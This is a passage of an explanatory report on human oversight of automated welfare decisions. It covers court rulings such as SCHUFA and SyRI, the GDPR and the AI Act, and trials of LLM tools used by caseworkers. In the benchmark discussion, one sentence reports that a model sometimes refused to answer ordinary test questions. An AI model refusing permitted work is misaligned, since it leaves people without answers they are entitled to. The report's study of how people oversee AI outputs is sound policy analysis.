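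The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it properly because it would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

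Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the Court accepted the German court's account of how strongly banks relied on the scores. How strongly decision-makers rely on a score is therefore a question of fact, which other courts will have to answer for each system.

To decide whether a human made the decision, a court would have to find out how a benefits officer reviews fraud flags as well as how often she agrees with them. Suppose she receives 200 flags a week and stops the benefit in 198 of the cases. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the flag looks like the real decision, because flagged claimants lose their benefit 99 percent of the time. But if she phones every claimant, checks their bank statements and finds that 198 of the flags were right, she is relying on her own evidence. If she approves each flag in a minute without opening the file, her review is nominal,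 and the agency has in effect made 198 automated decisions.

The Dutch childcare benefit model would have been a harder case. Officials cleared so many of the claims it selected that its score does not look like the final decision. But when the model selected a new claim, the tax office withheld payment before an official had looked at it. Weeks without the money are arguably a serious effect for a poor parent, so the selection could count as an automated decision even if the final decision did not.

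A cautious court could also limit SCHUFA to cases where one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. An agency that runs its own model has the information a claimant needs, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. But an agency that buys scores from a company is much more like the German banks that used SCHUFA's scores.

Even if a court decides that the flags are automated decisions, the agency can keep using them if a law authorises them. That law must let claimants give their side, challenge the result and have a person review it, and the agency must give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 therefore protects claimants mainly by requiring a person to make the decision, and relies on explanation and challenge where a law lets the software decide.

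In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the change. The GDPR amendments were still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

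The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let her respond, challenge the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a British agency has more freedom to automate a decision about someone's earnings than one about her disability. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", much like the regulators' test. But it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful, so a minister who wanted faster decisions could require very little human involvement.

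### What the AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than the decisions made with them. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits and whether an authority should grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

An agency cannot avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by adding an official. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags applications for possible fraud and hands them to an official, which is high-risk because the flag alone can lead to delay or suspension. The officer with 200 flags a week might take her agency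 outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act would still apply.

Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt if they do not profile anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the official reviews the relevant information in those reports before deciding. This condition is weak because agencies usually buy summarising tools so that staff can read less. However, a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk because its answers influence the outcome.

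Article 14 of the AI Act, which appears as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company that supplies a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

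Other articles require the agency to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The agency must also tell claimants that it is using the system. Before first using the system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights and describe how the human oversight will work.

These duties cover several things that reviewers have lacked. If Australia's aged care algorithm were a high-risk AI system in the EU, for instance, the government would struggle to justify telling assessors that they must accept the algorithm's funding level. But Article 14 does not say how much time an official needs, and nobody has to measure how many false flags she catches. Even if she is aware of automation bias, she still needs evidence, such as a payslip, to check a flag against. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a match made by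 facial recognition or other software that identifies people at a distance before anyone acts on it. That rule has some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the Act has no equivalent for decisions to stop a family's benefits.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to any kind of automated processing.

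The duties for benefits systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

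### Courts that did not need to find the human

Some of the most important rulings on welfare software did not depend on whether a person had made the decision. The Dutch government used SyRI, a different system from the childcare benefit model, to link data about people in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. It produced reports on residents who seemed worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

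The government had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, so the judges could not check whether the model discriminated, and residents could not know that the system had singled them out. An official still had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. The court left open whether a report counted as an automated decision under Article 22, because it would have struck down the law either way. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments could use new technology for it, but not with so little transparency. The ruling limited the system itself, so it protected everyone in those neighbourhoods, including people who would never have complained.

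South Africa's High Court also limited a system that used software to screen applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand ($23) a month to people with no income. From 2022 people could apply only online, and the software checked their bank accounts and government databases. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million that year, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Some of the people the software rejected presumably did have an income, so the drop doesn't measure wrongful exclusions. But the software could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative.

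In January 2025 the court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It did not hold that all automation is unlawful. Adding a human approver would have done little for the people who were rejected, because an official applying the same definition of income would have rejected them too. Claimants needed a better definition and a chance to explain the deposit, and even the appeal process was online only. The government appealed, and the automated checks could survive if it wins. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

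The American approach is older than this software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before it stops their benefits. Recipients can present evidence and question witnesses, and the person who decides must be impartial, base the decision on what came out at the hearing and explain it. Recipients therefore get reasons and an appeal to a human decider, whether a clerk or a computer first proposed to cut them off.

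The timing of the hearing matters because a family that gets one before its benefits stop can keep buying food while the agency looks for its mistake. The Dutch parents and the Indian pensioners had to do without the money while they tried to prove they were entitled to it.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court narrowed the rule by letting the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedures would reduce that risk, and what those procedures would cost the government. Evidence that a system wrongly flags many people strengthens the case for a hearing before benefits stop. But a claimant who doesn't know how the software works will find it hard to produce that evidence, and she still has to ask for the hearing.

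Under Australian social security law, the head of the department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions. The law then treats each decision as the head's own, even though the head has never seen the file.

Requiring a human decision can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter saying that he would owe no further interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said the letter was a mistake. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

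iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the federal government moved in 2026 to legislate on automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work. If the law follows the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, it will protect people through explanations, review and outside scrutiny of the rules rather than by making an official approve each decision. The government would miss an opportunity if it settled the legal status of automated decisions without giving anyone the power to inspect the software.

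### Green's case against human oversight laws

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks governments have put far too much faith in officials' ability to oversee government algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

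Green argues that each approach fails for a different reason. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial systems, which already involve a person, and they give agencies an incentive to add a person who does nothing. A right to human review afterwards requires people who have already been harmed to ask for it. Relying on officials' discretion works only if they can tell good advice from bad, and most of the research Green cites found that they can't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release.

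The seven policies that require meaningful involvement suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. None of them, including the EU regulators' guidelines, defines "meaningful" precisely enough for an agency to know whether it has complied. For example, an agency couldn't tell from them whether the officer who approves 198 flags out of 200 is meaningfully involved.

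Green's second objection is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool by saying it would do little unintended harm because staff used their own discretion. A promise of human oversight can end an argument about whether the algorithm is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

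The evidence for the first objection is weaker in benefits offices than Green suggests. Many of the studies concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, while benefits officials usually have to check facts. The Allegheny screeners, whom Green acknowledges as an exception, did correct many wrong scores. A fairer conclusion is that officials can correct some systems under some conditions, and that lawmakers have seldom checked whether those conditions exist. That is enough to support Green's second objection, because an agency should not cite its reviewers as a safeguard if it has not tested them.

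Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight", which would neither abandon human oversight nor ban algorithms. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, does not suit the task or is untrustworthy, whoever reviewed the output. Second, the agency would publish the justification, and could not start using the algorithm until it had passed a public review.

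The AI Act's impact assessment includes only part of what Green proposes. The agency must describe its human oversight and notify a regulator, but it does not have to prove that the oversight works or wait for public approval. Green's proposal would have required the Dutch tax office to explain why officials could not see the reasons for a score, and the Australian government to explain what would happen to people with irregular earnings.

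Public approval does little to protect an unpopular minority, however. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI, and its members had pressed for a tough line on benefit fraud. Australian ministers approved Robodebt based on a proposal that hid the scheme's main flaw. Green's first stage, which requires evidence, seems more valuable than the second, but courts would still need to enforce rights that voters are willing to ignore.

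### The case for a named decider

Defenders of human decisions can reply that a reviewer is there to hear facts that nobody thought to put in the system, as well as to raise average accuracy. An official with the power to act on such facts could have helped the deaf woman in Indiana who lost her benefits over a telephone interview. A study of 10,000 ordinary cases might show that reviewers do slightly more harm than good, without measuring how much they can help someone like her. Green accepts part of this, since he cites philosophical arguments that justice in individual cases sometimes requires human judgement.

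The other purpose is to make someone accountable for the decision. A claimant can ask a named official for her reasons, and a court can test whether she considered the evidence. If no official is responsible, the agency can blame the vendor and the vendor can blame the data. Having to give reasons in her own name may also make an official examine a case more carefully before she stops someone's income.

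This argument is good only when the named official has real power over the decision. Naming an officer who has a minute to review each flagged case gives the public someone to blame but doesn't give the claimant anyone who can help. She also did not choose the software, the threshold or the number of files. In Robodebt, the people with the most to answer for were senior officials who never handled a claim. To make someone answerable, the law should therefore require the naming of both the official who decided the claim and the executive who approved the system and certified that its reviewers could do their job.

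## What happens when benefits staff work with language models?

Benefits agencies have begun to give their staff large language models (LLMs) for some of the reading and writing involved in decisions. An official still signs each decision and, in Britain at least, is responsible for whatever the model wrote. Researchers have studied how people use such help in two trials. In one, nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly on their own. In the other, unemployment officials in Colorado edited most of the text the model gave them.

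### What agencies use the models for

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) delivers benefits to 70 million Americans. In April 2025 it was introducing a staff chatbot for drafting, summarising and research, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). The agency had said it would use technology to make up for job cuts. It also plans to improve a tool that analyses medical records in disability claims, with help from TMF, a federal technology fund (*Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*).

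In August 2026, SSA was still asking outsiders how it should find and choose its AI projects (SSA, 2026). It publishes a list of them through its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which calls AI "super intelligence". According to the page, the agency has used "super intelligence" for more than 20 years, so the term must cover software much older than LLMs.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lifted a ban on staff use of large language models in May 2025, except for the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Trendall, 2025). DWP's *Artificial intelligence security policy* requires staff to check what an AI tool produces and take responsibility for it. In a six-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 3,549 employees saved an average of 19 minutes a day, according to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026).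 Most of them worked in head-office roles, so the trial provides little evidence about benefit decisions.

The department's frontline tools are less advanced. Marlon Woodley, a compliance officer, built a prototype assistant in a few hours to check claims for discrepancies, and it won £50,000 of development work in a civil service contest (Government Transformation's *DWP casework assistance tool wins civil service competition* (2026)). The department also has software that flags urgent messages from people on Universal Credit. The department considered LLMs for this but does not use them, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*.

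Published examples of software that drafts part of a decision are rarer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to fill in parts of draft memos about veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals. Completing a memo by hand could take 30 to 60 minutes. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) quotes the department as saying the tool "does not make any decisions about the claims". The department calls it machine learning and does not say whether it is an LLM.

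Some chatbots answer claimants directly, with no official present to notice a wrong answer. In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 members of the public asked 26,000 questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other services, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

### Why a summary is harder to check than a score

A risk score may give an official a bad reason to open a file, but it doesn't change what she finds there. An LLM that summarises the file determines which facts she reads and how they are worded.

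Suppose a man claims unemployment pay after walking out of his job. His file has 40 pages, and a letter on page 31 says that he had collapsed at work the week before. A language model summarizes the file as, "The claimant left voluntarily after a disagreement with his manager." This is true but omits the collapse, and an official who reads only the summary will probably refuse him. She would have to read the file to find the omission. If that takes 30 minutes and reading the summary takes two, a full check uses up all the time the model was supposed to save. A rule that staff must check the output leaves open how much of the file they have to read.

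*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers and staff at a Canadian child welfare agency used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, to assess from case notes whether families were progressing towards agreed goals. The model could help staff track routine progress, but it missed developments that only someone with social work training would recognise as important. Staff most wanted help with identifying those developments. A newer model would probably miss fewer of them, but an official relying on its summaries would still have trouble knowing what had been missed.

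LLMs also give reasons for their answers. An official may distrust an unexplained score of 0.9, but a paragraph that cites a rule and applies it to the claimant looks like a colleague's work, even if the rule doesn't exist. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found in experiments from 2024 and early 2025 that chatbots often left out eligibility criteria for American benefits and risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. Those models are now obsolete, and better models make fewer mistakes, so officials may get less practice at spotting them.

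Finally, unlike a coded rule, an LLM usually generates text partly at random, so it may give a different answer when an official repeats a question or another official rephrases it.

### Caseworkers who followed wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examines how a chatbot's accuracy affects its users. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. These caseworkers, who had four years of experience on average, help people apply for food assistance (SNAP) and many other programmes.

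Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question asked whether a client could claim a deduction for travel to a medical appointment, which depends on her age and whether she is disabled. The questions covered topics that government officials often get wrong, and at least two professional SNAP auditors verified each answer. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

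A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one, which appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They chose at random how many wrong suggestions each caseworker would see, from none to 21 out of 45, so the suggestions were between 53 and 100 percent accurate.

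Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing. With suggestions that were 53 to 73 percent accurate, they scored 57 percent. Their scores rose to 73 percent when the suggestions were 80 to 93 percent accurate, but only to 76 percent when accuracy was 96 to 100 percent. Even a mediocre chatbot helped on average, but caseworkers still rejected a good deal of nearly perfect advice.

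Many caseworkers also accepted wrong advice from the chatbot on questions they would have answered correctly without it. For 35 of the questions, the researchers showed some caseworkers a plausible but wrong suggestion. On the easy questions in this group, caseworkers got 75 percent of answers right without advice and only 29.7 percent with wrong advice. Gosciak and colleagues call this a two-thirds reduction, though it is closer to 60 percent.

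Caseworkers had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means the two were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly. Caseworkers said they followed the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. An agency therefore can't learn whether its chatbot is accurate by asking the people who use it.

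The suggestions did not save time either. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. About 37 percent of the participants failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too. The results were similar without them.

### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

Whether a chatbot helps depends on how often it is right, and on how well its users would do without it. Let u be the share of questions that caseworkers get right alone, r the share they get right with correct advice, and w the share with wrong advice. If the chatbot is right a share a of the time, its users will on average score

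ar + (1 − a)w.

The chatbot breaks even when this equals u, which happens when

a = (u − w) / (r − w).

On the easy questions, caseworkers scored 75 percent alone, 85.4 percent with correct advice and 29.7 percent with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy is therefore (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81 percent. A chatbot that is right less often than that would lower caseworkers' scores. The same calculation gives very different results for the other questions.

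| Difficulty | Questions | Right without advice | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Caseworkers did no better than guessing on the hard questions, so almost any advice would help them there. A chatbot that was right 70 percent of the time at every level of difficulty would raise their score on hard questions from 22 to 51 percent but lower it on easy ones from 75 to 69 percent. Average accuracy would rise, but some clients with simple questions would get worse answers than before.

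The 81 percent figure is only a rough guide because it rests on four easy questions. The researchers also used the control group's answers to decide which questions were easy, so some questions may have counted as easy because the group was lucky. If caseworkers could really answer only 65 percent of the easy questions unaided, the break-even accuracy would be 63 percent. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestion they could find for each question, which probably makes wrong advice look more harmful than it usually is.

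For comparison, Gosciak and colleagues tested a real chatbot built for caseworkers by Nava, a company that works on government services. It answered 85 percent of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent when it had to answer in its own words. Real chatbots are usually more accurate on easy questions than hard ones, so Nava's may have been well above the break-even point on the questions where that mattered. An agency would have to measure this separately for each kind of question.

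The caseworkers in this trial do not decide claims. If a caseworker wrongly tells a client that she qualifies, an official at the agency may still catch the mistake, but a client wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, and the agency will have no decision to review or count. Bad advice can also harm people who already receive benefits. LLMs sometimes generated advice that clients did not have to report a cash gift from a relative, and a client who believed this could later face a demand for repayment.

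### Officials who rewrote the drafts

Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on a different task. The state's unemployment officials, called adjudicators, must find out why someone left a job. A worker who quits may still qualify for benefits if she had a good enough reason, such as unsafe conditions. When the worker's and employer's accounts are unclear or contradictory, the adjudicator sends further questions to one or both parties.

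The researchers built a tool that suggested topics to ask about and then drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Claimants' records could not leave the agency's computers, so the tool ran on LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers trained it further on 46,000 examples from the work of adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, and used a larger model to improve the examples' wording.

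Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each worked with the tool one week and without it the next, in random order. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators finished a few more of the simplest claims very quickly, but on complicated ones they spent the saved time editing. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool. Adjudicators were no more likely to send questions when they used the tool, but when they did send them, they asked an average of 4.3 rather than 3.8, which means a little more work for claimants.

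All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and four thought it saved time. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they were poor judges of how much the software helped them.

The adjudicators, however, used the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and almost never discarded it entirely. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to those the model had produced alone. Magesh and colleagues report little sign of over-reliance. That is a reasonable description of how the adjudicators worked, but the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial did not measure how often adjudicators catch them. An adjudicator can improve the wording of five questions without noticing that the model left out the sixth. The trial also did not measure whether the questions led to more accurate decisions about benefits.

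The most puzzling result is that reviewers preferred both the model's unedited drafts and the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without help to those Colorado had sent when it first handled these claims. They preferred the model's drafts in 54 percent of comparisons and the originals in 31 percent, although with only 90 comparisons this could be chance. They preferred the adjudicators' unaided questions by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average. They also had no backlog to clear and could see the relevant information in one place, and knowing that researchers were studying them may have made them more careful. Any of these could explain why the tool did not help. If the main reason was the lack of a backlog, a busy office might benefit more from the tool, or its staff might stop editing the drafts.

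The tool seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these adjudicators' drafts worse than their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but not when they used it. If a larger trial finds the same, a claimant's chances might depend less on who handles her claim. But two people are too few to establish that, and the researchers identified them by the adjudicators' own opinions of the tool.

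### Why the two trials came out differently

The Los Angeles caseworkers received a finished answer. A caseworker who was unsure of the rule could accept the answer or trust her own memory, but nothing on the screen would help her judge which was right. The Colorado adjudicators received a list of draft questions, which they could improve bit by bit without deciding whether the model was right. A poor draft was also less dangerous, because the worker and the employer would still have a chance to supply the facts.

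The adjudicators also knew their subject better. They handle one programme, while nonprofit caseworkers advise on a dozen or more, and only 4 percent of the caseworkers in the trial said they were very familiar with the material. Eligibility workers who decide SNAP claims get more training in its rules, so they might resist wrong advice better than the caseworkers did, but nobody has repeated the trial with them.

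Access to evidence probably mattered as well. The adjudicators could compare the draft with the claimant's and the employer's statements, while the Los Angeles caseworkers saw only a few facts about an invented client and had no policy manual. Earlier evidence on officials and scores is consistent with this, since the child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania who corrected faulty scores could also open the original records.

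The adjudicators could take several minutes over a draft, while the caseworkers had less than a minute per question. The trials differ in so many other respects, including what they measured, that nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results. In Los Angeles the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and could count how many caseworkers followed them. If they had measured only how often people edited a draft, they might have found less cause for concern.

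### When caseworkers can ignore the chatbot

Caseworkers may not use a chatbot when they have the choice, unlike participants in a trial, who see a suggestion whether or not they want one. Nava gave its chatbot to 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks, as Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65 percent of them used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time, except among a few enthusiasts at organisations that kept up training and encouragement. Nava's own staff helped write the evaluation and reported these disappointing figures openly.

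The pilot produced better evidence on how the chatbot was used and what people thought of it than on whether it helped. There were some signs that it made the work less of a strain, but too few caseworkers answered the final survey to be sure. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the same evaluation, says that the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules but omits this caveat.

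Both pages also say that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This estimate comes from the trial with 125 caseworkers, in which the average score rose from 49 to 70 percent. Those caseworkers saw suggestions that experts had selected beforehand and did not have to ask the chatbot anything. It is unknown whether the 61 people in the pilot gave their clients better advice.

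Nava's chatbot takes its information only from approved sources and links to them, so caseworkers can check its answers. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations improve accuracy as well as trust. A citation helps only if someone opens it, and a caseworker who is with a client may be reassured by a citation without opening it.

### One household, two rankings

In Los Angeles and Colorado, people worked with the models' suggestions. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) instead asked LLMs to decide which homeless households in St. Louis should get help first, which is part of an official's job. They used real assessments from 2021 to 2024 of single adults, families and young people. To keep this information private, they ran two small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on their own computers.

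The researchers showed each model two households at a time and asked which should have priority for longer-term housing. They did this for about 40 percent of all possible pairs, combined the results into a ranking, and then repeated the whole process. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.48 for single adults to 0.03 for young people, both from DeepSeek. A correlation of 0.03 means that a young person's place in the first ranking was almost useless for predicting their place in the second.

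The models' rankings also bore almost no relation to two official scores of how vulnerable the households were. This is weaker evidence against LLMs, because the instructions mentioned need and available resources but did not explain how the official scores worked. The scores are also an imperfect standard, since critics say they are biased and they only weakly predicted who got housing. But these limitations don't excuse a model's inconsistent rankings between runs, which are unfair because a household's place in the queue then depends on when someone ran the program.

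These models were weak even when the paper came out. Pokharel and colleagues also tested stronger ones, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, on ten public examples, and these mostly gave consistent answers when asked about the same pair again. The study's worst figures therefore show what a cautious agency might have got in 2025 by running a small model on its own machines, not what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

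The best evidence on the consistency of current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 LLMs that researchers at Google published in November. Its 544 questions, which most people find easy, come in groups of four, each made up of a question and three slight variations on it. The five most consistent models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. A model counted as consistent on a group only if it answered each of the four versions correctly four times, with no mistakes in 16 tries. The same five models met that standard on an average of 86 percent of groups.

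Models that perform similarly on a single try can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test of consistency, partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

The failure rates do not measure how often models would fail in a benefits office, because the questions are not about benefits and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine most consistent models passed the stricter test in 83 to 97 percent of groups. But agencies receive many images, such as scanned payslips and handwritten letters, and reading text in pictures was one of the models' weaker skills.

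Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only on some tries. In a benefits office, a model that always misreads a rule would harm everyone in the same situation, like a badly coded formula, but a tester who asks the right question once will find the error. If the model is wrong one time in 20, a single test will probably miss the error. The claimants the model harms will have nothing in common, so they are unlikely to find each other and complain together.

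The wording of a wrong answer may not show that it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues used another LLM to label the wrong answers, and found that models from Anthropic expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 7 percent for OpenAI's. An official who checked only the answers that sounded unsure would therefore miss most of the mistakes. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so it is unclear whether answers that express doubt are more likely to be wrong.

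### What can a reviewer add when the model knows the rules better?

On written questions about benefit rules, some models already do better than some of the people who use them. In the Los Angeles trial, unaided caseworkers scored 49 percent, while Nava's chatbot would have scored between 76 and 82 percent on the same questions. Caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96 to 100 percent accurate scored 76 percent, but would have scored at least 96 percent if they had copied every suggestion.

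The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a model gets 980 out of 1,000 routine claims right. An official reviews them all and corrects half of the 20 mistakes, but she also wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct results, which is about 20 claims. There are now about 30 mistakes instead of 20. Her review would reduce the number of mistakes only if she wrongly changed fewer than about 1 in 100 correct results. As the model improves, she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct results that she could wrongly change.

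The trial's results are a good argument against having officials recheck routine calculations from memory. They are a much weaker argument for letting the model decide alone, because everyone in the trial was given the facts and had to answer only about the rule. In India, Australia and the Netherlands, the facts were a large part of the problem. Even an excellent LLM would have refused Bismillah Bee in Telangana if it had relied on the same false match, whereas an official could have visited her.

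A model can also do some of the fact-finding. The Colorado tool drafted questions to workers and employers, and an agency could let a stronger model send them and read the replies. The agency would still need an official when someone can't reply in the expected way, or when a claimant gives a believable explanation but has no document that a program would accept.

Language models may also make mistakes on unusual claims. In 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a well-known version of the question or accepted a false premise, and ignored the detail that made this one different. People make this mistake too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people in the study named a real treaty. Even so, an official who has spoken to the claimant may know the detail that matters and can check the model's draft against it.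 An official who has only the model's summary may not see that detail, because the model may have left it out.

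## How should a welfare agency set up and test human review?

If an agency expects officials to catch a program's mistakes, it should test their ability to do so before the program affects anyone's benefits. Once the program is in use, officials make few decisions without it, so the agency loses its best point of comparison.

### Before buying the software

Lawyers should examine the rule that the software will apply, because human review cannot make an unlawful debt lawful. They should test it on awkward examples, such as a man who earned a whole year's wages in six months. This is the cheapest check, though it might delay a launch by some weeks. Australian government lawyers raised doubts about income averaging in 2014, and officials concealed them. Publishing the advice would make such concealment harder.

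The agency should then find out what causes its errors, because it may not need software to fix them. US Digital Response, a nonprofit, spent six months doing this with Arizona, Maryland and North Carolina. Its team interviewed staff, shadowed caseworkers and analysed audits of food assistance (SNAP), according to the National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy*. If many errors come from one confusing question on a form, rewriting the question costs less than flagging everyone who misunderstood it.

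Agencies can also use data to correct hunches. In *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), the Better Government Lab at Georgetown University analysed SNAP audits from 2017 to 2023. Self-employed households often had small errors, but they were less likely than employees to have errors large enough to count. The lab is still checking this finding against states' fuller records. If it holds, a state that singled out the self-employed would be burdening the wrong people.

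If software still seems useful, the agency can compare officials alone, the tool alone and both together on past cases. Suppose it selects 600 old claims and has investigators establish the right answer to each from scratch. The agency runs the tool on all of them, then gives each claim to one official who sees the tool's output and another who doesn't. It counts wrongful exclusions, wrongful inclusions and minutes spent. At three hours per claim, the investigations would take 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

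The agency needs all three results because officials with a tool can do worse than the tool alone, as most of the Swedish caseworkers did. But tests on old files underestimate what officials can do, since an official reviewing a claim from 2022 can no longer phone the claimant to ask about a missing payslip. So the next step is to run the tool on current claims without letting its output affect anyone.

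### How Amsterdam tested a fraud model and dropped it

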